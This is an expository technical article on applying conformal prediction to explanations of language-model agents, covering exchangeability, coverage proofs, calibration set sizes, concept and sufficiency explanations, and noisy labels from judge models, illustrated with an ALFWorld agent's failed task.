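# Statistical coverage guarantees for explanations of agents that act over time

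## Conformal prediction, exchangeability and explanations of agents

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for small samples as well as large ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to work that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators began publishing in 1998. Researchers now also apply it to explanations of agents. An agent here is a program that works on a task by observing, acting and observing the result, and most agents in this literature run on large language models. An explanation identifies what accounts for the agent's actions.

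In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that failed a task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent, a fine-tuned Llama-2 language model, had to place a roll of paper next to the toilet. It began sensibly, moving towards the toilet and searching the shelves. Midway through, it stopped searching, wrote that the roll was in a drawer that did not exist, and issued actions on that drawer.

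A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, with observations, actions and results in order. A step is one action and what the agent saw before and after it. Someone who asks what went wrong with the paper roll could reasonably accept several quite different answers.

One answer is to list the concepts that held at a step, where a concept is any property a person can name. When the agent turned to the drawer, "holding the paper roll" was false and "all shelves searched" was probably false too, which makes the turn look like a mistake. *State2Explanation* (2023) similarly defines a concept-based explanation as a set of concepts attached to a state and the action taken in it. Some concepts, such as "rotate wrist", only make sense over several consecutive state-action pairs. In *Bridging the Gap* (2020), the user supplies the concepts, and the system learns a classifier for each and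 marks every step of a trace with the concepts that hold there.

Another possible answer is a single step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake from which the agents cannot recover. For the paper roll, the obvious candidate is the step where the drawer first appears, though a strict reader might blame an earlier one. People do disagree about which step is decisive. The annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) marked the decisive step in failed runs by hand. Their guideline allowed for some subjectivity, and they discussed doubtful cases and voted on them.

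Another approach uses the language model's activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes at every step, instead of the agent's visible behaviour. Kaur and colleagues train linear probes, which are linear classifiers, on these activations to label each step as successful or failing. On the paper-roll trajectory, a good probe would output "on track" while the agent searched the shelves and "failing" from the drawer onwards.

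Each of these involves a case $x$ (a trajectory, or a step with its history) and an unknown answer $y$ from a list of candidates. For the decisive error, the candidates are the steps of the trajectory, and for the internal state, they are two labels. For concepts, the list grows quickly, and five yes-or-no concepts already give 32 candidates. A model that guesses $y$ will sometimes be wrong, and conformal prediction turns its guesses into a set of candidates that misses $y$ at a known rate.

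### Exchangeability

The method needs one assumption about the data. Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if they have the same joint distribution in every order, that is, if for every permutation $\sigma$

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Equivalently, exchangeability means that if you know the $n$ values but not their order, every order is equally likely. The last value is therefore equally likely to be any of them.

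Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable variables can be strongly dependent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two zero-or-one variables, where $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ each have probability 3/8 and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 1/8. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. Each variable is 1 with probability 1/2, but if the first is 1, the probability that the second is also 1 falls to 1/4.

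Pólya's urn also produces draws that are exchangeable but not independent. The urn starts with one black and one white marble, and each marble drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. Each draw therefore makes its own colour more likely next time, but the probability of a sequence depends only on how many marbles of each colour it contains, not on their order. For example, the sequence black, black, white has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and white, black, black has probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac12 = \frac1{12}$.

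Exchangeability rules out dependence that is tied to position. In a sequence of three entries, for example, the first might be a fair coin toss, the second a copy of the first, and the third a new toss. Each entry on its own is equally likely to be heads or tails, but heads, heads, tails happens a quarter of the time, while the reordering heads, tails, heads never happens. The steps of one trajectory resemble this sequence because what an agent sees at step five depends on what it did at step four. Separate attempts at tasks from a common pool are much more plausibly exchangeable.

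### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The running example is the decisive error. The user needs a calibration set of $n$ failed trajectories that have known decisive errors and were not used to train the model. The user also picks a miscoverage level $\alpha$, the error rate they consider tolerable.

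1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that is larger the worse the candidate $y$ fits the case $x$. If a model estimates the probability that step $y$ is the decisive error, then 1 minus that probability will do.
2. Compute the score of the known right answer in each calibration case: $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$.
3. Sort these $n$ scores and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. (The brackets mean "round up".) This is the threshold $\hat q$.
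4. For a new case $X_{n+1}$, return the prediction set, which is every candidate $y$ with $s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat q$.

Suppose the paper-roll trajectory had eight steps, and the model gave the fifth a probability of 0.45, the sixth 0.25, and each of the others at most 0.10. The fifth step scores 0.55, the sixth 0.75, and the rest at least 0.90. With a threshold of 0.80, the prediction set contains the fifth and sixth steps. The set would be empty if the threshold were 0.50, which the method permits.

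The calibration cases have to be separate from the training data because models overfit. A model's scores on its training cases are too small, so a threshold taken from them is too low, and prediction sets for new cases miss the correct answer more often than they should. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids holding data back by retraining the model once for every candidate answer, with the new case included. This makes better use of scarce data but is impractical for most large models.

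### Why the set contains the right answer

The result is this: if the $n$ calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the prediction set. Statisticians call the probability on the left marginal coverage. "Marginal" means that it averages over the random draw of the calibration cases and of the new case together.

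To prove this, let $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ be the score of the new case's unknown true answer, and suppose for now that no two scores tie. The same fixed function $s$ computes every score, so exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores. Every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is then equally likely, so $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$.

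The threshold comes from the $n$ calibration scores alone, so there is one gap left to close. $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all the scores exactly when at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it. That happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ does not exceed the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which is $\hat q$. And $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$ is precisely the condition for the true answer to enter the set. So

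$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up never lowers a number and raises it by less than one, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$. Feng and colleagues use nearly the same argument to prove coverage for the decisive error, treating each whole failed trajectory as one case.

Ties don't weaken the lower bound, because a candidate whose score equals the threshold is included in the prediction set. They do weaken the upper bound, to which Angelopoulos and colleagues must add the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. Such ties can occur with agents because a score that averages a handful of pass-or-fail reruns can take only a few values, so many cases will share one. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the upper bound.

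Nowhere does the argument use the quality of the model.

### Nineteen calibration cases

In an example with $n = 19$ labelled failures and $\alpha = 0.1$, the paper-roll failure is the twentieth case. The rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, with one score above it. The prediction set misses the new case's true answer only if that answer's score ranks 19th or 20th among all twenty scores. This has probability 2/20, so coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

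The rank uses $n+1$ rather than $n$ because the new case's score also takes a place in the ordering. With $n = 20$ calibration cases and a 90% target, the correct rank is $\lceil 21 \times 0.9 \rceil = 19$, which gives coverage of 19/21, about 90.5%. Using 90% of $n$ would give rank 18 and coverage of 18/21, about 86%.

| Calibration cases | $\alpha$ | Rank of the threshold | Coverage if no scores tie |
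|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 9 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 19 | 0.10 | 18 | 18/20 = 90% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 19 | 19/21 ≈ 90.5% |
| 18 | 0.05 | 19 (does not exist) | 100%, with every candidate in the set |
| 19 | 0.05 | 19 | 19/20 = 95% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99 | 99/100 = 99% |

The row with 18 cases shows that the method needs a minimum number of calibration cases. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the rank is $\lceil 19 \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 18.05 \rceil = 19$, but a list of 18 scores has no 19th entry. The convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so the method returns every candidate. For the paper roll, the explanation would be "the decisive error is somewhere in the trajectory", which is true but uninformative. In general, the rank exists only if $(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n$, or equivalently $n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$. An error rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and 1% needs at least 99.

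Even a calibration set of the minimum size gives an unstable threshold, because the threshold is then the largest calibration score and one outlier can push it very high. Small calibration sets are a bigger problem for agents than for, say, image classifiers, because labels are expensive. The human-labelled benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* supplies 184 usable failures, and Feng and colleagues know of no other academic dataset in which people have marked the erroneous step. That is enough for $\alpha = 0.05$, but it leaves few failures per threshold if each type of task needs its own.

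### The same method as a p-value

Some papers on agents never mention prediction sets and work with conformal p-values. The mathematics is the same. For a candidate answer $y$, count the calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's own, add one for the candidate itself, and divide by $n+1$:

$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge s(X_{n+1}, y)\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means the candidate fits worse than nearly all the right answers in the calibration set. The p-value is not the probability that the candidate is right.

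The prediction set consists of exactly those candidates with $p^y > \alpha$. The method excludes a candidate when its score exceeds $\hat q$, which means that at least $k$ calibration scores lie below the candidate's score. Then at most $n - k$ lie at or above it, so $p^y \le \frac{n-k+1}{n+1} = 1 - \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$. The same steps in reverse show that every candidate with $p^y \le \alpha$ is excluded. With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, a candidate that scores above 17 of them has a p-value of 3/20 and stays in the set, while one that scores above 18 has a p-value of 2/20 and is excluded.

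Now consider the p-value of the true answer. If no scores tie, its rank is equally likely to be any of $1, \dots, n+1$, so its p-value is equally likely to be any of $\frac{1}{n+1}, \frac{2}{n+1}, \dots, 1$. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the number of these values at or below $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down. Hence

$$\mathbb{P}(p \le \varepsilon) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon (n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

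and a p-value strictly below $\varepsilon$ is rarer still, or at most equally common. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the inequality survives them.

Kaur and colleagues use this form. They compare a new item with a reference collection and flag it as foreign when its p-value falls below $\varepsilon$. The bound says that an item that does belong is flagged with probability at most $\varepsilon$. They assume independent draws from one distribution, though exchangeability would be enough, and they describe the p-values as uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. This is only approximately true for a finite calibration set, because with $n$ cases the p-values can only be multiples of $1/(n+1)$. Their bound still holds, but in small samples the false alarm rate can be noticeably lower than $\varepsilon$. With 19 cases and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the only possible p-value below 0.1 is 0.05,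 so the false alarm rate is 5% instead of 10%. The same spacing again gives the minimum calibration size, since with 18 cases the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, about 0.053, and no item can be flagged at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

### What coverage leaves open

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the set. If a scorer ignores the trajectory and gives every step a random number, coverage still holds, but each wrong step has the same 90% chance of entering the set as the right one. An eight-step trajectory then yields a set of about seven steps. The upper bound of $1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$ does not limit the size either, because it applies only to how often the set contains the right step. Small sets require a good score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the single most important decision in using the method.

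The theorem guarantees 90% coverage on average, not for the paper roll in particular. Coverage could be 99% on tasks where the agent fetches something and 81% on tasks where it has to clean something, if the two are equally common. Guaranteeing coverage for a chosen subgroup or a single case, which is called conditional coverage, requires more than exchangeability.

The guarantee also applies to only one new case at a time. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask for the chance that two new cases both get a correct set from the same calibration data. With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is $\frac{18}{20} \cdot \frac{19}{21}$, about 81%. For ten new cases, the same pattern gives $\frac{18}{20} \cdot \frac{19}{21} \cdots \frac{27}{29}$, about 42%. So ten explanations, each with 90% coverage, are more likely than not to include a wrong one, even when all the cases are exchangeable.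 Someone who wants a correct explanation for every step of a ten-step trajectory faces this problem and must also deal with the dependence between steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that split conformal prediction applied separately at each step gives no guarantee for the trajectory.

The method treats the labels in the calibration set as the right answers, even when they are wrong. If annotators habitually blame the drawer when the real mistake was an unsearched shelf, the 90% coverage guarantee will apply to the drawer.

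### Routes around the dependence between steps

Feng and colleagues treat each failed trajectory as one case, so the steps inside it may depend on each other in any way. Kaur and colleagues calibrate a success-or-failure label for the agent's internal state at each step. One can also run the ordinary procedure on dependent data and prove a limit on how much coverage can be lost to the dependence. Online methods adjust the threshold while the agent is running, loosening it after a miss and tightening it after a hit. Other researchers test whether a proposed explanation holds or estimate how much a given factor contributed, rather than trying to cover the right explanation.

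## What an explanation is checked against

Conformal prediction needs a known right answer for every calibration case. For a photograph of a handwritten digit, a person can supply one. Nobody can look up why an agent turned to a drawer that did not exist, so researchers have to decide what counts as the right answer. Some use concepts that people have annotated. Others use the model's own behaviour, removing part of its input and checking whether its output changes. Where neither is practical, they use an estimate, such as a reward or the output of a second model used as a judge. The same coverage theorem applies to all of these, but the meaning of 90% coverage depends on which one is used. Most of the experiments so far use images, where the cases are separate and exchangeability is easy to defend.

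### Annotated concepts

*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covers concept bottleneck models, which predict a label in two stages. A network $h$ scores each of $C$ concepts in the input, and a second network $g$, the head, computes the label from those scores alone. Their method, unSENN, calibrates on inputs for which people have marked every concept as present or absent.

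Write $\tilde h_j$ for the model's score for concept $j$, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, and $c_j$ for the annotation, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Sort the concepts by the model's scores, so that $[1]$ is the concept it rates highest. The user chooses how many top concepts $K$ to consider and how much weight $\lambda$ the others get. Qian and colleagues write the nonconformity score in two forms, with an equals sign between them. One is

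$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(1-\tilde h_{[j]}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=K+1}^{C}\tilde h_{[j]}$$

and the other is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big|c_{[j]}-\tilde h_{[j]}\big|+\lambda\sum_{j=K+1}^{C}\big|c_{[j]}-\tilde h_{[j]}\big|.$$

The annotation $c$ appears only in the latter. The two agree if the annotated concepts are exactly the model's own top $K$, but in general they differ.

Suppose that for the moment the paper-roll agent turned to the drawer, a model gives "near the toilet" 0.9, "all shelves searched" 0.7 and "holding the paper roll" 0.2. With $K=2$ and $\lambda=0$, the formula without annotations gives $0.1+0.3=0.4$. If an annotator marked "all shelves searched" as false, the formula with annotations gives $0.1+0.7=0.8$.

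The theorem covers the annotated concepts only if the formula for the score includes the annotations. Without them, every candidate set of concepts for a given input gets the same score, so the method has to admit all the candidates or none, depending on how confident the model is. Coverage of 90% would then mean only that a new input has a 90% chance of scoring no worse than a threshold on the model's confidence, and this would remain true even if the annotators had marked concepts at random.

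The second reading is probably the intended one. In the conference version, Qian and colleagues use separate symbols for the model's top $K$ and the annotated set, and they state the theorem for the annotated set. They also report that blurred images tend to get larger concept sets than clear ones. A score based on confidence alone would have the opposite effect, because a blurred image's score would exceed the threshold and its concept set would be empty.

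However, the experiments use $\lambda=0$, so concepts outside the model's top $K$ add nothing to the score. In the example, the score would stay at 0.8 whether "holding the paper roll" were true or false, so the prediction set would contain both versions of every candidate it admits. Coverage holds, but it is uninformative about the concepts the model ranks low, including any it has overlooked.

The experiments use two image datasets. In MNIST, the concept is a handwritten digit and the label is a range such as "4 or 5". In CIFAR-100, the concept is a class such as "baby" or "woman" and the label is a broader class such as "people". Qian and colleagues hold out 10% of the data for calibration and repeat each experiment ten times. A naive baseline adds concepts in order of predicted probability until their total probability passes 1 minus the permitted error. The table gives the share of true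 concepts missing from the sets.

| Permitted error | unSENN, MNIST | Naive, MNIST | unSENN, CIFAR-100 | Naive, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.003 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.139 | 0.004 | 0.137 | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.174 | 0.005 | 0.177 | 0.136 |

unSENN stays just under the permitted error everywhere, while the naive baseline exceeds it on CIFAR-100 at 0.05. On MNIST the baseline misses almost nothing. Qian and colleagues count this against it, on the grounds that a method should use its whole error allowance to make the sets smaller. But they report no sizes for the concept sets, so the table doesn't show that the baseline's sets were large. MNIST is easy enough that a good network nearly always names the digit correctly, and a method that misses 9.4% of digits there is probably discarding right answers.

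These concepts are also unusually convenient because each image has exactly one, which is just a finer label. Several concepts can hold at the same step of an agent's trajectory, and people may disagree about whether "all shelves searched" is true, though they rarely disagree about whether an image shows a 4.

### From covered concepts to covered labels

unSENN also produces a set of labels. For each possible label, it searches for concept scores that lie within the calibrated distance of the model's own scores and make the head output that label. If the search succeeds, the label goes into the set. The search uses gradients in the manner of an adversarial attack, which looks for a small change that flips a network's output.

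Qian and colleagues claim that this set contains the true label with the chosen probability. They prove that the scores are exchangeable and then apply the usual rank argument. With annotations in the score and $\lambda=1$, this shows that the true concepts lie within the calibrated distance of the model's scores with that probability, but not that the true label is in the set. That conclusion also requires the head to output the true label when given the true concepts, and the search to find those concepts. If the head gets 5% of labels wrong even with perfect concepts, the argument supports only 85% coverage at a 90% target.

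The reported results suggest that this matters in practice. On CIFAR-100, with a permitted error of 0.1, unSENN gave a single correct label for 84.7% of images, and the average set size was 1.03. No set should be empty, because the model's own scores are always within the permitted distance of themselves, so at most about 3% of images can have more than one label. Even if all of those sets contained the true label, coverage would be about 88%. Ordinary conformal prediction on the labels did worse, with a single correct label for 80.5% of images and an average set size of 1.15. On MNIST, unSENN gave a single correct label for 98.8% of images.

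Some self-explaining networks learn their concepts instead of taking them from people. They compress each input into a short vector and learn prototypes, which are reference points among those vectors. The "concepts" of a new input are its distances to the prototypes. These distances have no annotations to be checked against, so Qian and colleagues calibrate on class labels. Their score is the smallest change to the distances that makes the classification head output the true class with high confidence.

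This supplies the step that was missing above, because a score below the threshold means by definition that some nearby vector yields the true label, and a good enough search will find it. On MNIST the method gave a single correct label for 98.4% of images. However, the guarantee covers only the label. The calibration does not test whether prototype 7 means anything, or whether it is the right explanation for a given digit.

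### The model's own behaviour

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) avoids annotations by looking for a part of the image that is sufficient for the classifier's decision, meaning that the classifier predicts the same class when it is given only that part. Anyone who can run the classifier can check whether a part is sufficient.

They start from an existing attribution method, which gives each pixel $j$ a number $\phi_j$ for its contribution to the predicted class. Such numbers make a heatmap, but they don't indicate where the important region ends. Conformal calibration supplies the cut-off. For a calibration image $x_i$ and a cut-off $\tau$, keep the pixels with $\phi_j \ge \tau$, set all others to a fixed baseline value, and run the classifier again. The image's score is the highest cut-off that leaves the predicted class unchanged:

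$$\sigma_i=\sup\{\tau : \text{class}(x_i \text{ restricted to } \phi_j\ge\tau)=\text{class}(x_i)\}.$$

A high score means that a few pixels suffice. This is a conformity score, meaning that larger is better, so calibration runs in the opposite direction from before. It sets the cut-off $\sigma_\varepsilon$ to the highest value that a fraction of about $1-\varepsilon$ of the calibration scores reach or exceed. For a new image, the explanation consists of the pixels at or above that cut-off.

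The printed rule for the cut-off adds one to the count of calibration scores, which makes the cut-off one rank too generous. With 19 images and a 90% target, the rule would guarantee 85% coverage. But the smallest calibration set has 936 images, and at that size the error lowers the guarantee by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The theorem itself has a larger gap. Alkhatib and Lowry claim that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the explanation contains the features needed to keep the predicted class. Calibration shows that the new image's score $\sigma_{k+1}$ is at least $\sigma_\varepsilon$ with roughly that probability. In that case, the explanation contains every pixel that sufficed at $\sigma_{k+1}$, and usually more. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that these extra pixels don't change the class. A classifier might predict "dog" from the face alone, switch to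 "cow" when a patch of grass is added, and return to "dog" only when the whole body is visible.

A stricter score would close the gap by defining $\sigma_i$ as the highest cut-off such that the class stays the same there *and at every lower cut-off*. Then $\sigma_{k+1}\ge\sigma_\varepsilon$ would directly imply that the explanation preserves the class, but the regions would be larger.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods on six datasets. They also tried replacing single pixels with super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A patch enters the explanation if enough of its pixels pass the cut-off. The table gives their results at 95% confidence for FastSHAP, the attribution method that generally gave the smallest regions.

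| Dataset | Image kept, super-pixels | Class unchanged, super-pixels | Image kept, pixels | Class unchanged, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 24.4% | 93.0% | 30.2% | 86.9% |
| Cards | 65.8% | 97.0% | 91.3% | 93.6% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36.1% | 94.9% | 18.9% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette | 36.7% | 96.0% | 37.4% | 84.8% |
| Flowers 102 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 56.6% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

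Super-pixels reach the 95% target on two datasets out of six, and single pixels on one. Chance doesn't explain the larger misses. On Oxford Pets, with 936 calibration images and 2,733 test images, random variation would typically move the result by about one percentage point, but the shortfall is 4.5 points. Alkhatib and Lowry conclude that super-pixels are more reliable at maintaining the guarantee. But a valid guarantee holds for every score, so a success rate that depends on the score suggests that the unstated assumption is the problem. Scattered pixels on a blank background are unlike the images the classifier was trained on, and adding a few more could plausibly flip its decision.

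Region size matters as much as fidelity here. With KernelSHAP, another attribution method, the super-pixel explanations kept between 94.5% and 98.9% of the image on average. They preserved the class at or above the target rate, which is expected when almost the entire image is kept.

This approach checks an explanation against the classifier's decision, whether or not that decision is correct. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf, a sufficient explanation shows which part of the image produced the label "wolf", which is useful for explaining a failure. The result depends on the baseline used to replace removed pixels, because a grey patch and random noise may lead to different regions.

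### The same check on an agent

Researchers can do a similar check on an agent they can re-run, though the check needs more setup. In the paper roll example, the features could be passages in the agent's history, such as the results of searching each shelf. Researchers would stop the agent just before it turned to the drawer, remove the passages with low attribution, let it choose again, and see whether it still chose the drawer.

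Removing a passage from an agent's history is harder than removing pixels from an image. If the passage about the third shelf is removed but a later line still refers to it, the history no longer makes sense, and the agent may act differently because of the contradiction. Replacing the passage with neutral text avoids some of this, but someone has to write that text for every kind of passage.

Agents also often choose actions at random from a distribution. Suppose the agent picks the drawer with probability 0.9 and a shelf with probability 0.1. Two runs from an identical history then agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so the action changes 18% of the time even when nothing is removed from the history. A workable check has to compare either the most likely actions or the distributions within some tolerance, and estimating either takes repeated runs. With 99 calibration trajectories,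 20 cut-offs and 10 runs at each cut-off, calibrating the explanation of one decision per trajectory takes 19,800 calls to the model.

Using only one decision from each trajectory keeps the calibration cases plausibly exchangeable. Explaining why the whole task failed would take much more work, because each run would have to start with the environment restored to exactly the same state and continue to the end of the task. After the first action that differs, the agent also sees new observations, so the original list of features no longer describes its input.

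### Judges, rewards and wrong labels

When human labels are too expensive and removal is impractical, an estimate can replace the right answer. A second language model can judge whether a step was a mistake, or repeated reruns from a step can give an average success rate. The guarantee then covers the estimate, including its errors, rather than the right answer. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) makes this point about noisy labels in general.

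One can instead treat the judge as the predictor and human ratings as the truth. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) does this for ratings of text summaries, with four judge models and four criteria. The prediction sets reached their target coverage in all 16 combinations at each of four error levels. At a 90% target, they contained on average between 2.82 and 4.51 ratings for coherence and relevance, but between 4.47 and 4.99 for fluency and consistency, which is nearly every rating on the scale. If sets calibrated on human ratings of agents' mistakes were as large as those for fluency, they would be nearly useless, and calibrating on the judge's verdicts instead would hide the problem.

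How far the true coverage can fall depends on how often the labels are wrong. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\tilde Y$ the noisy label and $\delta$ the probability that they differ. Whenever the set contains $\tilde Y$ and the label is correct, it contains $Y$ too, so

$$\mathbb P(Y\in C)\ \ge\ \mathbb P(\tilde Y\in C)-\mathbb P(\tilde Y\neq Y)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\delta.$$

With a 90% target and 5% wrong labels, coverage of the truth is at least 85%. A cautious user could therefore calibrate at $\alpha-\delta$ instead of $\alpha$. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) give such a correction in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, although their formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus. They doubt it will be very useful, because the amount of noise is hard to estimate.

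Their main argument is that the correction is usually unnecessary. When errors are random, true coverage tends to go up. Suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are replaced by a uniformly random choice among $K$ candidates. A random label falls into the set with probability equal to the set's share of the candidates, which gives

$$\mathbb P(\tilde Y\in C)=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb P(Y\in C)+\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbb E|C|}{K}.$$

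If there are ten candidates, the sets contain two on average, $\epsilon=0.05$, and coverage of the noisy labels is 90%, then coverage of the truth is $(0.90-0.01)/0.95$, or about 93.7%. Random labels fit poorly, so they raise the threshold and make the sets larger than necessary.

Experiments with images fit this pattern. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on the labels of one annotator and took the majority vote of about 50 annotators as the truth. The single annotator was wrong on about 5% of images, and coverage of the majority vote rose from 90% to about 93%. They also created a synthetic dataset with ten classes and flipped 5% of its labels. Uniform flips raised coverage to around 94%. When they instead relabelled the rarest class as the most common one, coverage fell. They say such errors occur in medicine, where an annotator may easily mark a rare abnormality as normal.

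Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, work out the size and direction of the effect without assuming anything about how the errors arise. They calibrate a separate threshold $\hat q_k$ for each label $k$. Let $F_k(t)$ be the probability that a case whose true label is $k$ has a score of at most $t$ for that label, and let $\tilde F_k(t)$ be the same probability for cases that merely carry the label $k$. They prove that

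$$\mathbb P(Y\in C\mid Y=k)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha+\mathbb E\big[F_k(\hat q_k)-\tilde F_k(\hat q_k)\big].$$

If the cases that have the label fit it better than the cases that should have it, the term in brackets is negative and the guarantee weakens.

An agent example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that 80% of truly failing steps are obvious, with nonconformity scores for "failing" spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The other 20% are subtle, with scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. With correct labels and a large calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.75, which covers all the obvious steps and half of the subtle ones. Now suppose a judge provides the labels and recognises only the obvious failures. The steps it marks as failing have scores between 0 and 0.5, so the threshold drops to 0.45. This covers 90% of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones. Coverage of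 the truly failing steps is therefore $0.8\times0.9=72\%$, although coverage measured against the judge's labels would still be 90%. In the formula, $F$ is 0.72 and $\tilde F$ is 0.90, a loss of 18 percentage points.

If the judge had missed the same number of failures at random, the steps it did mark would have had the usual mix of scores, so the threshold would have stayed at 0.75 and coverage at 90%. The share of wrong labels limits how far coverage can fall, but whether it falls at all depends on which labels are wrong.

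Einbinder and colleagues regard harmful noise as a pathological case. This is reasonable when a tired person is labeling photographs, but less convincing for agents, where the judge and the scorer may both be language models that read the same transcript. A mistake that is hard for one to detect is plausibly hard for the other, and this pattern reduces coverage in the example.

Existing corrections don't cover this case. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given if the noise level is known. That condition is realistic when people add the noise on purpose, as in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025). But the method also assumes that label errors depend only on the true label, not on the input, and a judge that overlooks subtle failures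 violates this assumption. The practical remedy is to have people check a random sample of the judge's labels, with attention to the cases that are hard for the scorer.

Numerical rewards behave similarly. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025), adding noise to the calibration values made the intervals too wide, so they covered the truth too often. Averaging a few reruns adds this kind of noise around the true success rate. Einbinder and colleagues found that intervals covered the truth too rarely when the values were consistently too high or had moved towards the average. A reward model that avoids extreme scores would shift values towards the average, and its intervals would be too narrow for steps that went very well or very badly.

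### A covered label and a concept the agent uses

Even a perfectly labelled concept may play no part in the agent's decision. A linear probe could detect "in a bathroom" from the paper-roll agent's activations with 99% accuracy because the task description mentions the toilet. Conformal sets built on that probe could be small and have the guaranteed coverage even if the agent chooses its next shelf the same way in every room.

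The coverage theorem doesn't establish whether an agent uses a concept to choose its action, because the theorem involves only the activations and the label. Two agents could have identical activations but different layers between those activations and the action, so that one uses the room and the other ignores it. The probe's outputs, the threshold and the coverage would be the same for both. Presenting a covered concept as the reason for an action therefore adds a causal claim that was not tested in calibration.

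Intervention experiments test that claim directly by changing the concept, leaving as much else as possible alone, and checking whether the action changes. This is simple in a concept bottleneck model. The head receives only the concept scores, so one can overwrite a score and recompute the output.

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a bottleneck into agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error. Each agent turns its history of observations and actions into a small number of learned concepts and uses them to estimate the value of its actions. The concepts have no annotations, so a conformal set has no concept labels to cover, but it is still possible to intervene on the concepts. For each concept, the network computes a probability $p$ that it is present, one vector for "present" and another for "absent". It then blends the two vectors in proportion to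 $p$. Changing $p$ from 1 to 0 replaces the "present" vector with the "absent" one, and anyone can see how the action values change.

However, a bottleneck doesn't determine what the concept means. Both vectors in this design depend on the agent's whole history, so they can carry information that has little to do with whether the concept is present. Sun and colleagues mention the general problem, called concept leakage, in which information gets past the bottleneck. If changing "enemy nearby" alters the action, the cause may be something else that the same vector encodes.

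Most language-model agents have no bottleneck, but researchers can edit the text the agent reads or alter its activations directly. Kaur and colleagues use the second method, called steering, alongside their probes. If pushing the activations along a concept's direction changes the action as predicted, and an equal push in a random direction does not, that is good evidence that the agent uses something along that direction. It is weaker evidence that the agent uses the named concept, because "failing" and "mentions a drawer" may lie along nearly the same direction. A large push can also take the activations outside their normal range, where the agent's behaviour reveals little about its ordinary decisions. If the action does not change, the agent may still use the concept, because it may also store the same information somewhere the edit did not change.

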